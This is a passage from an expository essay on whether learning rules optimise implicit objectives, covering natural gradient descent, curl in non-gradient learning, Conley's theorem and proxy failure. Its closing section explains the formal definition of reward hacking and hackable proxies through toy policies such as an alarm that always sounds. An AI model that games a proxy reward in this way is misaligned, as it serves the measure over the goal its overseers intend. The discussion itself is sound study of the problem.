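In the example, cos ψ is 3/5 and |sin ψ| is 4/5, so κ is 9, which c = ⅓ achieves. κ is 1 when the update points straight downhill, about 14 when ψ is 60 degrees, and about 13,000 at 89 degrees. At 90 degrees, to first order, the loss no longer falls, and no M exists. A larger κ also weakens the guarantee on how fast learning will settle.

### Setbacks, large steps and a test

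Real learning doesn't reduce the loss at every step. Suppose the loss runs 10, 11, 9, 10, 8, 9, 7. It rises half the time, but it is always lower two steps later. The averages of neighbouring pairs are 10.5, 10, 9.5, 9, 8.5, 8, which fall at every step. In general, if the loss is always lower after m steps, the average over m steps falls at each step by (L(t) − L(t + m))/m. Shoji and colleagues apply their theorem to this average, so it covers any rule that always lowers the loss over m steps, even if the loss rises at some of those steps.

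However, the averaged loss is not quite the loss that the designers wrote. Calculating the average over the next two steps from a given set of weights requires knowing where the rule will go next, so the averaged loss depends on the rule that descends it.

Large steps cause a different problem. In a counterexample from the published paper, the loss for a single weight θ is −θ + 2 sin θ, and the rule starts at θ = 0 and adds 2π each time. Every step lowers the loss by 2π, but it passes over a hill and a valley and lands where the loss slopes up to the right. Gradient descent would move left from there, while the rule moves right, and multiplying the gradient by a positive M can't reverse its direction.

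The 2024 version contained the conjecture that any sequence of updates that improves a score fits the natural gradient form. Given the counterexample, this can hold only if one may also replace the loss, and in that example the simpler loss −θ works. The original loss is enough for steps below a certain size, which depends on how sharply the loss curves.

Shoji and colleagues tried their construction on feedback alignment, a training method that some neuroscientists find more plausible than backpropagation. In the two-stage alarm, the correct update for the smoke weight includes v, the weight of the later connection. Feedback alignment replaces v with a fixed random number b. The smoke weight still moves in the right direction if b and v have the same sign. In a large network, the updates still help if the random feedback agrees well enough with the true error signal.

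The researchers used feedback alignment to train a two-layer linear network to recognise handwritten digits. The network improved, though not at every step. M didn't relate single backpropagation updates to single feedback-alignment updates in a simple way, because each update used a different batch of images. They therefore averaged the loss on test images over 300 steps and found the M that maps the weight updates to the negative gradient of that average.

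This illustrates the theorem more than it tests it, because the theorem guaranteed that a suitable M existed once the averaged loss was falling. The more useful result is κ, which the paper proposes as a measure of how good a particular set of random feedback connections is.

### What the theorem leaves open

The proof starts from a chosen loss L, which is needed to calculate d and then M. The theorem therefore can't be used to find a learning rule's objective from the rule alone.

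A single update also lowers many losses at once. Here are four that fall when the miswired alarm takes its step along (2, −1):

| Candidate loss | Downhill direction | Product with g | Smallest κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designers' fire loss | (2, 1) | 3 | 9 |
| −w₁ (make the smoke weight large) | (1, 0) | 2 | 2.6 |
| w₂ (make the heat weight small) | (0, −1) | 1 | 17.9 |
| w₂ − 2w₁ (move along g) | (2, −1) | 5 | 1 |

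Shoji and colleagues suggest 1/κ as a measure of how similar an update is to the downhill direction. This is reasonable when the loss is already known, but it would be useless for choosing between losses, because the last row, which just restates the update, gets the perfect score.

An update that raises a loss lowers its negative. When the smoke and heat readings are swapped, the miswired alarm raises the fire loss, so the theorem fails for that loss but holds for its negative. The same faulty wiring therefore performs natural gradient descent on the designers' objective in one building and on the negative of that objective in another.

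The extension to losses that change over time is even less restrictive, because it treats time as another coordinate alongside the weights. For example, the loss could be −t, where t is the elapsed time. This loss decreases under every learning rule, even one that cycles the weights forever, so every rule is natural gradient descent on it. The theorem doesn't exclude this loss, even though it doesn't measure performance.

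The theorem is not trivial for a fixed loss that someone cares about, because the rule has to lower the same function wherever the weights are, and some rules lower no such function. The theorem also refutes the argument that the brain's learning rules must be fundamentally unlike gradient descent because they fail the symmetry test. In another simulation, Shoji and colleagues took a linear system that fails this test but always settles to rest, and wrote it in natural gradient form. They acknowledge that mathematicians already knew the basic result for continuous motion with a Lyapunov function. Their additions include the averaging argument, the treatment of discrete and random steps, and the proof that all valid rulers have the same form.

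*On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (Surace, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) had already described a problem with choosing the ruler freely. The path that learning will take can't be predicted from the loss alone, because each ruler gives a different steepest path. A ruler for n weights involves n(n + 1)/2 separate functions, which makes 3 for the alarm's two weights and 500,500 for a network with a thousand weights. With that much freedom, a theory can fit almost any path to the minimum.

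Surace and colleagues give an example from neuroscience. In 2007 a researcher derived a rule for how a neuron adjusts two parameters of its response, using a particular cost function and the ordinary Euclidean metric to measure the size of a change. In 2013 another group kept the cost function, changed the metric and predicted different dynamics. Surace and colleagues would prefer that theorists choose a metric in advance for a biological reason, such as the energy a synapse uses for each kind of change. They also note that "natural gradient" often refers to one specific metric, the Fisher information metric, which measures a step by how much it changes a probability distribution. A metric constructed from the update it is meant to explain is natural only in a much weaker sense.

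### Objectives in disguise

Bredenberg and Savin show that a network's final weights don't determine its objective either. Weights that minimise L also minimise L³, eᴸ and any other function that rises whenever L rises.

That ambiguity is fairly harmless, since L and eᴸ rank every network in the same order. Ambiguity is more serious when objectives differ in substance but agree on the data at hand. Bredenberg and Savin say one objective can "masquerade" as another. For example, some theorists proposed that certain synapses change to keep a neuron's excitation and inhibition in balance. A later theory explained the balance as a side effect of a network learning to predict its sensory inputs. On simple data, even objectives as different as building a model of the world and removing noise from a signal can lead to much the same changes in synapses.

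One can always avoid the problem by choosing an objective that fits everything. Bredenberg and Savin consider the claim that a neural system's objective is to behave exactly as experimenters observe it to. No observation could contradict this claim, but it predicts nothing beyond the observations and doesn't simplify them. The last row of the table above is a small-scale version of the same objective.

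### When other rules look Hebbian

Inferring the learning rule from observed changes in synapses is also unreliable. Neuroscientists often treat Hebbian-looking changes as evidence against error-driven learning. Koplow, Poggio and Ziyin found in *Ubiquity of Emergent Hebbian Dynamics in Regularized Learning* (2026) that almost any learning rule can produce such changes when combined with weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step.

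Let G be the average learning signal, from whatever source, and γ the strength of the decay. The weights w change by G − γw. When they stop changing on average, the signal exactly replaces what decay removes, so G = γw. The average Hebbian update is Cw, where C is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The inner product of G and the Hebbian update is then γwᵀCw, or γ times the output variance, which is positive for any unit that responds to its inputs.

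For the alarm from the previous section, with C = diag(3, 1), weights (0.6, 0.8) and γ set to 0.1, the learning signal is (0.06, 0.08) and the Hebbian update is (1.8, 0.8). Their cosine similarity is 0.87, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions. To an observer who measured only the learning signal, it would look strongly Hebbian, whatever process had produced it.

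The weights don't have to be still. Let A be the cosine at exact balance, and let q be the size of the remaining average motion divided by the size of the decay term. The cosine is at least (A − q)/(1 + q). For the alarm, this lower bound is 0.25 when q = 0.5. Stronger decay makes q smaller for the same remaining motion.

Koplow and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a teacher network and varied both the decay and the source of the learning signal. Two sources were standard: stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from batches of data, and Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight. The third was direct feedback alignment, which sends the output error to every layer through fixed random connections. The fourth was the output of a random network that never learned anything. These are the average cosines between the learning signal and the Hebbian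 update at the end of training, over ten runs:

| Learning signal | No decay | γ = 0.00005 | γ = 0.0005 | γ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | −0.02 | 0.10 | 0.66 | weights fell to zero |
| SGD | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| Direct feedback alignment | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Random network | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

In a small transformer, the cosine for SGD rose from 0.00 to 0.88 over the same range of decay, but the cosine for the random network reached only 0.09. The direction of the effect is very general, but its size varies a lot.

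The random signal was also not fully random, because Koplow and colleagues chose the sign of each update to push the overall size of the weights towards a target of 100. Without some push of this kind, decay would have shrunk the weights to nothing. The rule therefore regulated the overall size of the weights, even though it learned nothing about the task.

Updates from gradient descent can look Hebbian, but that doesn't mean a Hebbian rule will follow the gradient. When the researchers trained a network with Oja's rule to classify photographs, it performed poorly, and by the end of training its updates had no consistent alignment with the gradient of the classification loss.

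Noise has the opposite effect to decay. Random disturbances to the weights make the output fluctuate, and the error signal counteracts the fluctuations, which looks anti-Hebbian. In the teacher experiments, the border between looking Hebbian and looking anti-Hebbian lay roughly where γ was proportional to the variance of the noise, as a simple calculation predicts. The networks that did best on new data were mostly close to this border and looked neither Hebbian nor anti-Hebbian.

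These results come mainly from small models. In larger ones, some layers looked anti-Hebbian even under strong decay, and Koplow and colleagues have no theory of when that happens. They don't doubt that real Hebbian learning is common in the brain. They call for experiments that can distinguish it from learning that only looks Hebbian.

### What would make an objective informative

Bredenberg and Savin judge an objective by how simple it is and how many phenomena it explains. In their view, the most useful predictions are ones that experimenters can test, that would refute the theory if they failed, and that rival theories don't share. The implicit objective of Oja's rule fits on one line and makes a testable prediction. If heat readings become three times as common as smoke readings, the alarm will shift from responding to smoke to responding to heat. An objective inferred from a finished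 set of updates may make no such prediction.

The real test of an objective is whether the system still meets it on new inputs, and even a written loss can fail that test. Suppose the correctly wired alarm learns only from fires in which smoke is 1 and heat is 0.5, with a target output of 1. Its designers could have written a loss that requires the output to equal the smoke reading, or one that requires it to equal twice the heat reading. On these fires the two losses are identical, so training is identical too. Starting from (0.2, 0.4), the weights settle at (0.68, 0.64), where both losses are zero.

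Then a mattress smoulders and gives off smoke without heat. The first loss is lowest at an output of 1 and the second at an output of 0. The alarm outputs 0.68.

A third objective, which nobody wrote down, predicts that number exactly. It is to choose, from all the weights that give the right answer on the training fires, the ones closest to the starting weights. Gradient descent does this here because every update moves the weights in proportion to the same pair of readings, so they never move in any other direction. This objective is just as simple as the other two. It depends on measuring distance in the ordinary way, and a different measure would have led to different weights and a different response to the mattress.

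## The view that some learning rules optimise nothing

The natural-gradient theorem covers only rules that keep lowering some loss, and some rules may not do that for any meaningful loss. Ninou and colleagues argue that ordinary features of the brain produce learning that follows no function's gradient. Ran goes further and proposes building autonomous learners from such dynamics. But a rule can lower some quantity without following any function's gradient, and much of the disagreement comes from conflating the two properties.

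### The symmetry test and the curl

The symmetry test, which Oja's rule failed, compares the effect of each weight on the other's motion. If the two weights move at rates F₁ and F₂, the motion can be ordinary gradient descent on some function V only if these effects match:

∂F₁/∂w₂ = ∂F₂/∂w₁

In a larger network, every pair of weights must pass the test. If they all pass at all values of the weights, V exists, and adding up the motion along any path recovers it. If a pair fails, the mismatch measures the curl, which is the rule's tendency to move the weights in circles.

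The simplest rule that doesn't follow a gradient changes the weights (w₁, w₂) at the rate (−w₂, w₁). The effect of w₂ on the change in w₁ is −1 and the effect of w₁ on the change in w₂ is 1, whereas a gradient requires the two to be equal. Weights that start at (1, 0) move round a circle and return to that point. No function of the weights can keep falling along the circle, because it would have to be lower when the weights return to (1, 0) than when they started there.

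Adding a pull towards the origin, (−w₁, −w₂), which is gradient descent on ½(w₁² + w₂²), makes the weights spiral inwards. The two effects are still −1 and 1, so the combined motion isn't the gradient of anything. But the squared length of the weights falls at every point except the origin, so it is a Lyapunov function for the rule.

Gradient and curl parts combine like this quite generally. McLachlan, Quispel and Robidoux, in *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems*, show that under mild conditions one can write any system with a Lyapunov function V as a matrix times the gradient of V. The symmetric part of the matrix lowers V, and the antisymmetric part moves the system along V's contours. One of their examples is

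dw₁/dt = −w₂ − w₁³

dw₂/dt = w₁ − w₂³

At (1, 1) the motion is (−2, 0). If V is half the squared distance from the origin, this is the sum of (−1, −1), which points in the direction of steepest descent, and (−1, 1), which runs along the contour of V.

The result of the test also depends on the metric used to measure distance between weights, as it did for Oja's rule. If a rule lowers some quantity whenever the weights change, then some metric makes the rule steepest descent on that quantity, except possibly at the resting points. In an example from Surace and colleagues, dx/dt = −x lowers x⁴, but the only metric that makes this steepest descent gives steps at x = 0 zero length. An asymmetric Jacobian on its own is therefore weak evidence that a rule optimises nothing. Weights that change and then return to their earlier values are much stronger evidence.

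### How brain-like networks produce curl

In a network of two neurons, A receives an outside input of 1, B receives an outside input of 2, and each excites the other. The connection from B to A has weight p, and the connection from A to B has weight q. For small weights, A's activity is about 1 + 2p and B's is about 2 + q. A Hebbian rule changes both weights at a rate equal to the product of the activities, which is roughly 2 + 4p + q. Each unit increase in q therefore raises p's rate of change by about 1, while each unit increase in p raises q's rate of change by about 4.

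This purely Hebbian pair fails only in the mild way that Oja's rule does, because rescaling one weight makes the effects equal. If the connection to A is anti-Hebbian instead, the effects become −1 and 4. Rescaling a weight can't make numbers of opposite sign equal, although a ruler that mixes the two weights sometimes can.

Most neurons either excite all their targets or inhibit all of them, a pattern called Dale's law. If A is inhibitory, the same thing happens without any anti-Hebbian synapse. B's activity is then about 2 − q, both weights change at a rate of about 2 + 4p − q, and the effects are again −1 and 4.

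Ninou and colleagues prove general versions of both results. When connections have the same weight in both directions and the inputs are all correlated, a recurrent network passes the test only if its synapses are all Hebbian or all anti-Hebbian. When the weights can differ by direction, no assignment of signs passes. Mixing excitatory and inhibitory cells also breaks the symmetry, unless the inhibitory cells receive no outside input.

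They present the similarity-matching network of Pehlevan and colleagues as an exception of this last kind, in which the wiring cancels the curl and learning descends a single energy. This seems to be a sign error. Suppose one input drives an excitatory neuron through weight a, and the neuron exchanges signals with an inhibitory one through weight b in each direction. For small b, Hebbian learning changes a at about a − ab² and b at about a²b. The derivative of the first rate with respect to b is −2ab, and the derivative of the second with respect to a is 2ab, whereas descent on a single energy would make them equal. Descent on the proposed energy would also shrink b, but Hebbian learning makes it grow. Pehlevan and colleagues themselves describe a game in which one set of weights lowers the objective and the other raises it. That description fits better and also accounts for the oscillations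 they saw.

### Two weights on a circle

To study curl in isolation, Ninou and colleagues turn to networks that learn from an error. In the smallest one, the input passes through weight w₁ to a hidden neuron and through w₂ to the output. A teacher multiplies its input by s, so the student is right whenever w₁w₂ = s. Gradient descent on the squared error moves the weights at the rates

dw₁/dt = w₂(s − w₁w₂)

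dw₂/dt = w₁(s − w₁w₂)

The researchers then reverse the sign of the second update. Both versions stop at the same places, but the Jacobian of the reversed one has rows

(−w₂², s − 2w₁w₂)

(2w₁w₂ − s, w₁²)

The off-diagonal entries are equal and opposite, so the test fails. At any solution, one eigenvalue is 0, which corresponds to sliding along the curve of solutions. The other is w₁² − w₂², the rate at which a small displacement away from the curve grows. The correct update of w₁ shrinks the displacement at rate w₂², while the reversed update of w₂ increases it at rate w₁². Solutions are therefore stable only where |w₂| is greater than |w₁|. With s = 1, (0.5, 2) is stable and (2, 0.5) isn't, though both networks compute the same function.

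The reversed rule also keeps w₁² + w₂² constant, because what one update adds to it the other removes. The weights can only move round a circle centred on the origin, and they find a solution only if that circle meets the solution curve. This requires w₁² + w₂² to be at least 2s. (The paper puts the boundary at s, but with s = 1 the solutions nearest the origin are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the sum is 2.) For s = 1 and loss ½(1 − w₁w₂)²:

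| Starting weights | Gradient descent | Second update reversed |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | reaches (1, 1), loss 0 | circles forever, loss between 0.49 and 0.51 |
| (2, −2) | reaches (0, 0), loss 0.5 | reaches (−0.36, −2.81), loss 0 |
| (2, −1) | reaches (1.82, 0.55), loss 0 | loss rises from 4.5 to 6.125, then falls to 0 at (−0.46, −2.19) |

In the first row, the student never learns anything. In the second, it beats gradient descent, which stalls at a saddle point at the origin, where the slope is zero but the loss is lower nearby. In practice, a little noise would eventually move gradient descent off the saddle, but this can take a long time.

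### Larger networks

In larger networks, Ninou and colleagues could make a less drastic change than reversing one of two updates. They could reverse the updates for a chosen fraction of the connections, either those from the inputs to the hidden neurons or those from the hidden neurons to the single output (the readout). Stability depended on the compression ratio c, the number of inputs divided by the number of hidden neurons.

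For reversed connections into the hidden layer, the boundary lies near c = 0.3, and the fraction reversed makes little difference to it. This again depends on the balance between pull and push, because having many hidden neurons per input strengthens the pull of the correct readout updates. With the random weights that the analysis assumes, the pull is stronger than the push in every direction when c is below 0.25, even if every connection into the hidden layer is reversed. The fraction matters a great deal for the readout, where at most half of the connections can be reversed before the solutions become unstable.

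The researchers checked this in simulated linear networks with 220 input and hidden neurons in total, in varying proportions. Each network trained on 250 examples for 100,000 passes. When they reversed too many connections into the hidden layer, for example 60% at c = 0.8, the weights fluctuated chaotically and the network performed badly.

Readout reversals were far less harmful. With c = 1 and 60% of the readout reversed, the original solutions were unstable, and a disturbance of 10⁻¹⁵ was enough to make the error of a network at one of them rise sharply. The error then fell as the weights reached a different, stable solution. Ninou and colleagues suspect that this recovery is related to the network having only one output, but they haven't tested this.

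They also found a case where curl helps. In nonlinear networks with 100 inputs and 10 hidden neurons, they reversed the update of one readout weight out of 1,010 weights. These networks learned faster than gradient descent when they had at least 500 training examples. The advantage shrank as they reversed the updates of more readout weights, but it remained when they reversed half. It was smaller with another common type of neuron, and it vanished when the teacher's function became too complicated for either method. The curl probably carries the weights past saddles, sometimes by temporarily increasing the loss, as described in the second row of the table.

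All of this concerns two-layer networks with random, independent inputs. Whether curl speeds up learning on realistic tasks remains open.

### No gradient, but a falling loss

These networks follow no gradient, but many of them still learn the task. The error multiplies every update, so learning stops wherever the error is zero, whatever the signs, which helps explain their success. That error is measured against the designers' target, so the networks have an explicit objective even though their weights do not descend any function.

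Ninou and colleagues offer the case as a counterexample to Shoji and colleagues, and the two-weight network is one. Weights that start near the origin return to where they began, so no loss can fall steadily along the way. The evidence is weaker for the larger networks. Ninou and colleagues note that the matrix relating those networks' updates to the gradient has both positive and negative eigenvalues, which natural gradient descent doesn't allow. But other matrices can relate the same updates to the gradient, and one of them might have only positive eigenvalues. The miswired fire alarm's update is also the downhill direction with one sign reversed, and a valid metric existed for it. When only a minority of the readout was reversed, the loss came down in every run the researchers saw, though they can't rule out starting weights for which it wouldn't. Those networks may well be doing natural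 gradient descent.

The paper suggests that the reversed connections can also be seen as adversaries whose objective is the negative of the task loss. Each part of the network then optimises something, though the whole may not. Game theory studies such situations. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, prove that in some games, under any continuous rule of adjustment that depends only on the current strategies, some starting points never lead to an equilibrium.

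### Ran's division of learning rules

Ran's criterion for whether a learning system optimises something is better than the symmetry test. A system is "scalar-reducible" if some smooth function V never rises along its motion, wherever it starts, and "scalar-irreducible" if no such function exists. Curl alone doesn't make a system irreducible, since some quantity falls along the inward spiral. By this definition, nearly all of machine learning is reducible, including Hebbian rules such as Oja's that are stated without an objective.

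The paper's main argument concerns systems that repeatedly reorganise themselves. Imagine a learner that settles into one mode of operation, then leaves it for another, and continues indefinitely with no noise or outside schedule to push it. Suppose that V never rises, and that every switch takes the learner through a region where V falls at some minimum rate. If V can only range from 0 to 1 and each switch lowers V by at least 0.1, the learner can switch at most ten times. A learner that switches endlessly therefore can't have a V that falls by some minimum amount at every switch.

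That reasoning is valid, but it is not enough to justify the classification, because V may also stay level, and Ran acknowledges that switching could continue forever in the region where it does. A worse problem is that the definition, as written, makes no system scalar-irreducible. A constant function never rises, so setting V = 0 everywhere satisfies the condition for any system.

Ruling out constant functions doesn't help much, because pure rotation leaves w₁² + w₂² unchanged, and that function varies with the weights. The paper classifies circular motion in two ways. When the motion arises from two players competing over the product xy, one lowering it and the other raising it, the paper counts it as reducible because it is generated by a single function, xy, which alternately rises and falls as the players circle. Later the paper adds the same circular motion to its own model and counts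 the result as irreducible because it has curl.

### Conley's theorem

A theorem from the 1970s explains why demanding a better V isn't enough to repair the definition. Charles Conley proved that every continuous flow on a compact space has a Lyapunov function that strictly decreases outside the "chain recurrent set", as summarised in Razvan's *On Conley's Fundamental Theorem of Dynamical Systems*. A set of weights is compact if it is bounded and includes its own edges.

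A point is chain recurrent if one can return to it by following the flow and adding occasional nudges, no matter how small the nudges must be. Milionis and colleagues compare this to an adversary who tampers with a computer's rounding errors to make a path look like a cycle. In their statement of the theorem, the function is constant on each connected piece of the chain recurrent set and has a different value on each.

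Conley's function need only be continuous, while Ran requires a differentiable one. An earlier proof closes this gap by showing that there is always such a function as smooth as the motion itself. *Existence of complete Lyapunov functions with prescribed orbital derivative* (Giesl, Hafstein and Suhr, 2021) builds on that proof and shows that the system constrains the function only loosely, since for any rate of decrease chosen in advance on a compact region outside the chain recurrent set, some function has that rate there.

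So every learning rule that amounts to a smooth flow has a quantity that never rises. The quantity is less informative when more of the space is chain recurrent. For the inward spiral, it falls everywhere except at the origin, which is the only chain recurrent point, but for pure rotation on a disc it is constant because every point is chain recurrent.

The two-weight network with the reversed update is more surprising, because it reliably reaches zero loss from (2, −1), yet Conley's function need not fall along the way. The network's solutions form a continuous curve. Once the weights reach a stable solution, tiny nudges can slide them along this curve, through (−1, −1), to an unstable solution. One more nudge sends them round a circle to a stable solution on the curve's other branch, and the same steps there bring them back to where they started. On any disc large enough to include that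 path, every point is chain recurrent, so Conley's function is constant and doesn't reflect the fact that the network often solves its task.

Ran's point about switching still holds given the theorem, but in a weaker form. A system that keeps reorganising itself must, in the long run, do so where Conley's function is constant, which is almost the same as saying that the system keeps coming back to where it was.

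### Behaviour without an implicit objective

If no informative quantity falls as a system learns, we can't predict its behaviour by ranking its states from worse to better or by looking for a minimum to find its endpoint, and we can't assume that it will settle at all. All three limits apply to the chaotic networks.

A learning rule that optimises nothing may still be quite predictable. The reversed two-weight network has no implicit objective in any useful sense, yet its starting weights fix the circle they move on, and from that circle one can calculate whether it will succeed and with which weights. The trained network can also behave exactly like one trained by gradient descent. Gradient descent from (0.1, 0.1) and the reversed rule from (2, −2) end with different weights, but w₁w₂ is 1 in both cases, so the two networks give the same output for every input. If a much larger network came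 to pursue a goal, that would depend on its final weights, whether or not learning had followed a gradient to reach them.

A score can also influence a system that has no gradient to follow. Ran's own model consists of a small circuit that can be quiet or oscillate, and two slowly changing parameters that determine which it does. The paper's summary table lists the model's objective as "None", but the model computes "badness", a weighted sum of how inactive, repetitive and monotonous the circuit has recently been. When badness stays high for long enough, the parameters start to move in a circular motion, which carries them to new settings. They stop when badness drops.

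In the simulations, a version without the circular motion switched once and then got stuck with high badness, while the full model kept switching and held badness lower. The parameters keep moving while badness is high and stay put while it is low. This is enough to favour settings with low badness, even though the parameters never follow its slope.

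## The view that gaming comes from selection on a proxy

John and colleagues argue for a view on which feedback like Ran's badness score is enough for gaming, even though it provides no gradient. They claim that whenever a process rewards, copies or keeps things according to an imperfect measure of a goal, a pressure arises that makes the measure a worse guide to that goal. They call the result "proxy failure", meaning that the proxy tracks the goal less well, though it may still be useful. This can happen without an explicit loss function or deliberate cheating.

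### Regulators, agents and proxies

In 1902 the French colonial government in Hanoi, afraid of plague, began paying rat catchers for dead rats. When the corpses piled up, it switched to paying one cent per tail and opened the scheme to everyone in the city. Residents brought in thousands. Soon live rats without tails appeared, perhaps because catchers had spared them to breed, and some people started farming rats. When the programme ended, the farmed rats went free and the rat population surged.

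John and colleagues describe such cases with four terms. A regulator is the part of a system that pursues a goal by giving feedback. The goal is the state that the regulator seeks to establish. Agents are whatever the feedback acts on, and the proxy is an output or property of each agent that the regulator uses to approximate the goal. Here is how the terms apply to four of their cases:

| Case | Regulator | Goal | Agents | Proxy |
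|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi | colonial government | fewer rats | residents | rat tails |
| Addiction | the brain's system for prioritising actions | wellbeing | neural representations of actions | dopamine signals |
| Mate choice | females | fit mates | males | red colouring |
| Marsupial birth | mother | healthy offspring | newborns | speed in reaching a teat |

These terms are broader than they sound. A regulator needs only an apparent goal, which, unlike a pursued goal, doesn't have to be represented in any part of the system. Agents don't have to be conscious or even active, but they must have more than one way of producing the proxy.

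A regulator that could reward the goal directly would not need a proxy. John and colleagues think regulators can rarely do this, for three reasons. Regulators can't observe most goals directly. For example, nobody could keep a continuous count of rats. They also can't foresee every consequence of what they reward. Finally, they have to choose between options, which usually means reducing many considerations to a single scale.

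The pressure towards failure arises when two conditions hold:

1. Feedback depends on the proxy and has consequences for the agents.
2. The system is complex enough that some routes to the proxy are partly independent of the goal.

In Hanoi, killing rats served both the proxy and the goal, while breeding them raised the proxy and damaged the goal. John and colleagues observe that actions which raise only the proxy often seem to take less effort than actions which serve both. Agents don't have to look for these easier actions, because random variation will eventually produce them and the feedback will then favour them.

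The Hebbian alarm in the restaurant kitchen does not meet the first condition, because the owner's judgement had no effect on the alarm. Response strength was therefore a bad measure, but this was not a case of proxy failure. The condition would hold if the owner threw out the quieter alarms and copied the louder ones, even if the learning rule inside each alarm stayed the same.

In *Proxy failures in practice*, a commentary published with the article, Kapeller, Pühringer and colleagues (2024) point out that bad measures of this kind are common. Scientific publishers, for example, have profit margins of 20 to 40%, partly because researchers write and review papers for them without payment. Profit is therefore a poor measure of these firms' performance, even if no feedback is making the measure worse.

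The second condition has less support. John and colleagues suggest that in more complex systems, the best way to raise the proxy is less likely to also be the best way to reach the goal. They say that this hypothesis still needs rigorous testing, and that it is unclear what a formal model of their general mechanism would look like. Their evidence is a long list of cases where proxies failed, which can't be used to estimate how often proxies work.

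### Dopamine, red feathers and newborn marsupials

Addiction is the case most like a learning rule, because the feedback acts on synapses. A brain can't work out how every action will affect a person's wellbeing. According to John and colleagues, it relies partly on dopamine, a chemical signal they treat as a proxy for value. Bursts of dopamine accompany unexpected rewards and help adjust the synapses involved in the actions that led to those rewards. Neural representations of possible actions compete for attention, time and energy, and those with stronger synapses tend to win.

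Many addictive drugs raise dopamine directly. This strengthens the patterns that led to taking the drug, whatever the drug does to the person's health. The brain can also become less sensitive to dopamine, so the person needs larger doses and other activities lose their appeal. All this happens without any intent to cheat among the competing representations. However, the plain Hebbian rule has no signal that, like dopamine, carries information about the results of behaviour.

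Whether anything has failed here depends on the person's goal. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988 that addicts' choices reflect their preferences, in which case the proxy matches the goal. Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, suggests that a drug has hijacked the reward system if the preference for it is only temporary, and that a real goal is one that outlasts temporary preferences. By this test, nicotine would have hijacked the reward system of a smoker who keeps trying to quit, but not of one who has never wanted to.

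In the ecological cases, the feedback is survival or mating. Females of many bird and fish species prefer redder males. Biologists often regard red carotenoid pigments as honest signals of fitness, either because they require a lot of resources or because they depend on the animal's metabolism. But some male fish make other pigments that may require fewer resources, some male birds have feather structures that make their pigment look more vivid, and females can't always tell the difference.

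Some marsupials give birth to more young than they can feed. One observer saw 18 newborn opossums reach a pouch and compete for 13 teats. John and colleagues interpret this race as a test of quality that newborns pass by having unusually strong forearms, so a weaker infant that put its growth into its arms could beat a healthier one. That is plausible, but they give no measurements showing that the winners are less healthy.

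John and colleagues have more historical evidence for a case involving a pregnancy hormone. In the ancestors of today's primates, mothers used luteinising hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable. Embryos then evolved a mimic, chorionic gonadotropin. Over several rounds, embryos evolved to produce enormous amounts of it, mothers evolved to require those amounts, and mutations made the hormone last longer in the blood. John and colleagues call such an arms race a "proxy treadmill", in which the regulator creates something new to exploit each time it raises the standard or adds a test.

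### What keeps proxies useful

The most important limit on proxy failure is selection on the regulator itself. A firm whose bonus scheme rewards the wrong things may go bankrupt, and a female who often chooses unhealthy mates will leave fewer surviving offspring. This check can work through several levels. If a sales department pays its staff per call, the staff may cut calls short and sell less. The department then misses its revenue target, which gives its managers a reason to fix the scheme. John and colleagues expect the worst and longest-lasting failures in institutions that face few such checks.

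Some proxies are hard to fake because they depend directly on the goal. Others stay informative even as everyone produces more of them, for example when healthy animals can sustain a larger display than sick ones.

A regulator can also weaken the feedback. In economists' models of pay, the easier a performance measure is to distort, the less an employer should tie pay to it. John and colleagues see this as the reason so many firms pay fixed wages.

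### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, provide the formal definition that John and colleagues lack. It concerns policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect under one reward function, and J₂(π) the total under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

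J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, some change of policy looks like an improvement by one measure and a deterioration by the other. For example, suppose a fire alarm can follow three policies:

| Policy | True value | Average loudness | Share of fires caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never sound | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sound only for fires | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Always sound | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Loudness is a hackable proxy, because changing from the second policy to the third raises loudness from 0.1 to 1 but lowers the true value from 10 to 4. The share of fires caught isn't hackable here. It is the same under the second and third policies, but the definition allows ties. If the alarm couldn't sound constantly, loudness would be unhackable too. Hackability therefore depends on which policies are available as well as on the proxy.

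Randomness makes unhackable proxies much rarer. Suppose the alarm's policy can also be chosen at random each day. If it sounds only for fires on 90% of days and stays silent on the rest, its true value is 9 and it catches 90% of fires. An alarm that always sounds catches every fire but has a true value of only 4. The share of fires caught is now hackable, because switching from the random policy to always sounding raises it while lowering the true value.

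Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens generally. If the set of available policies contains all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. Restricting the set to policies that are nearly optimal, or to policies that are nearly free of randomness, doesn't change this. If the set is finite and its policies don't all behave alike, there is always an unhackable proxy that neither gives every policy the same value nor ranks them exactly as the true reward does. They conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting the available policies, limiting the optimisation, or not optimising a reward function at all.

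A proxy can leave something out and still be unhackable. In another of their examples, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable, because a clean attic scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition canonical but particularly strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, however small the difference and however unlikely the system is to find either policy. A hackable proxy therefore won't necessarily mislead the system. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a way to solve climate change, yet the existence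 of such a policy could make its reward hackable.

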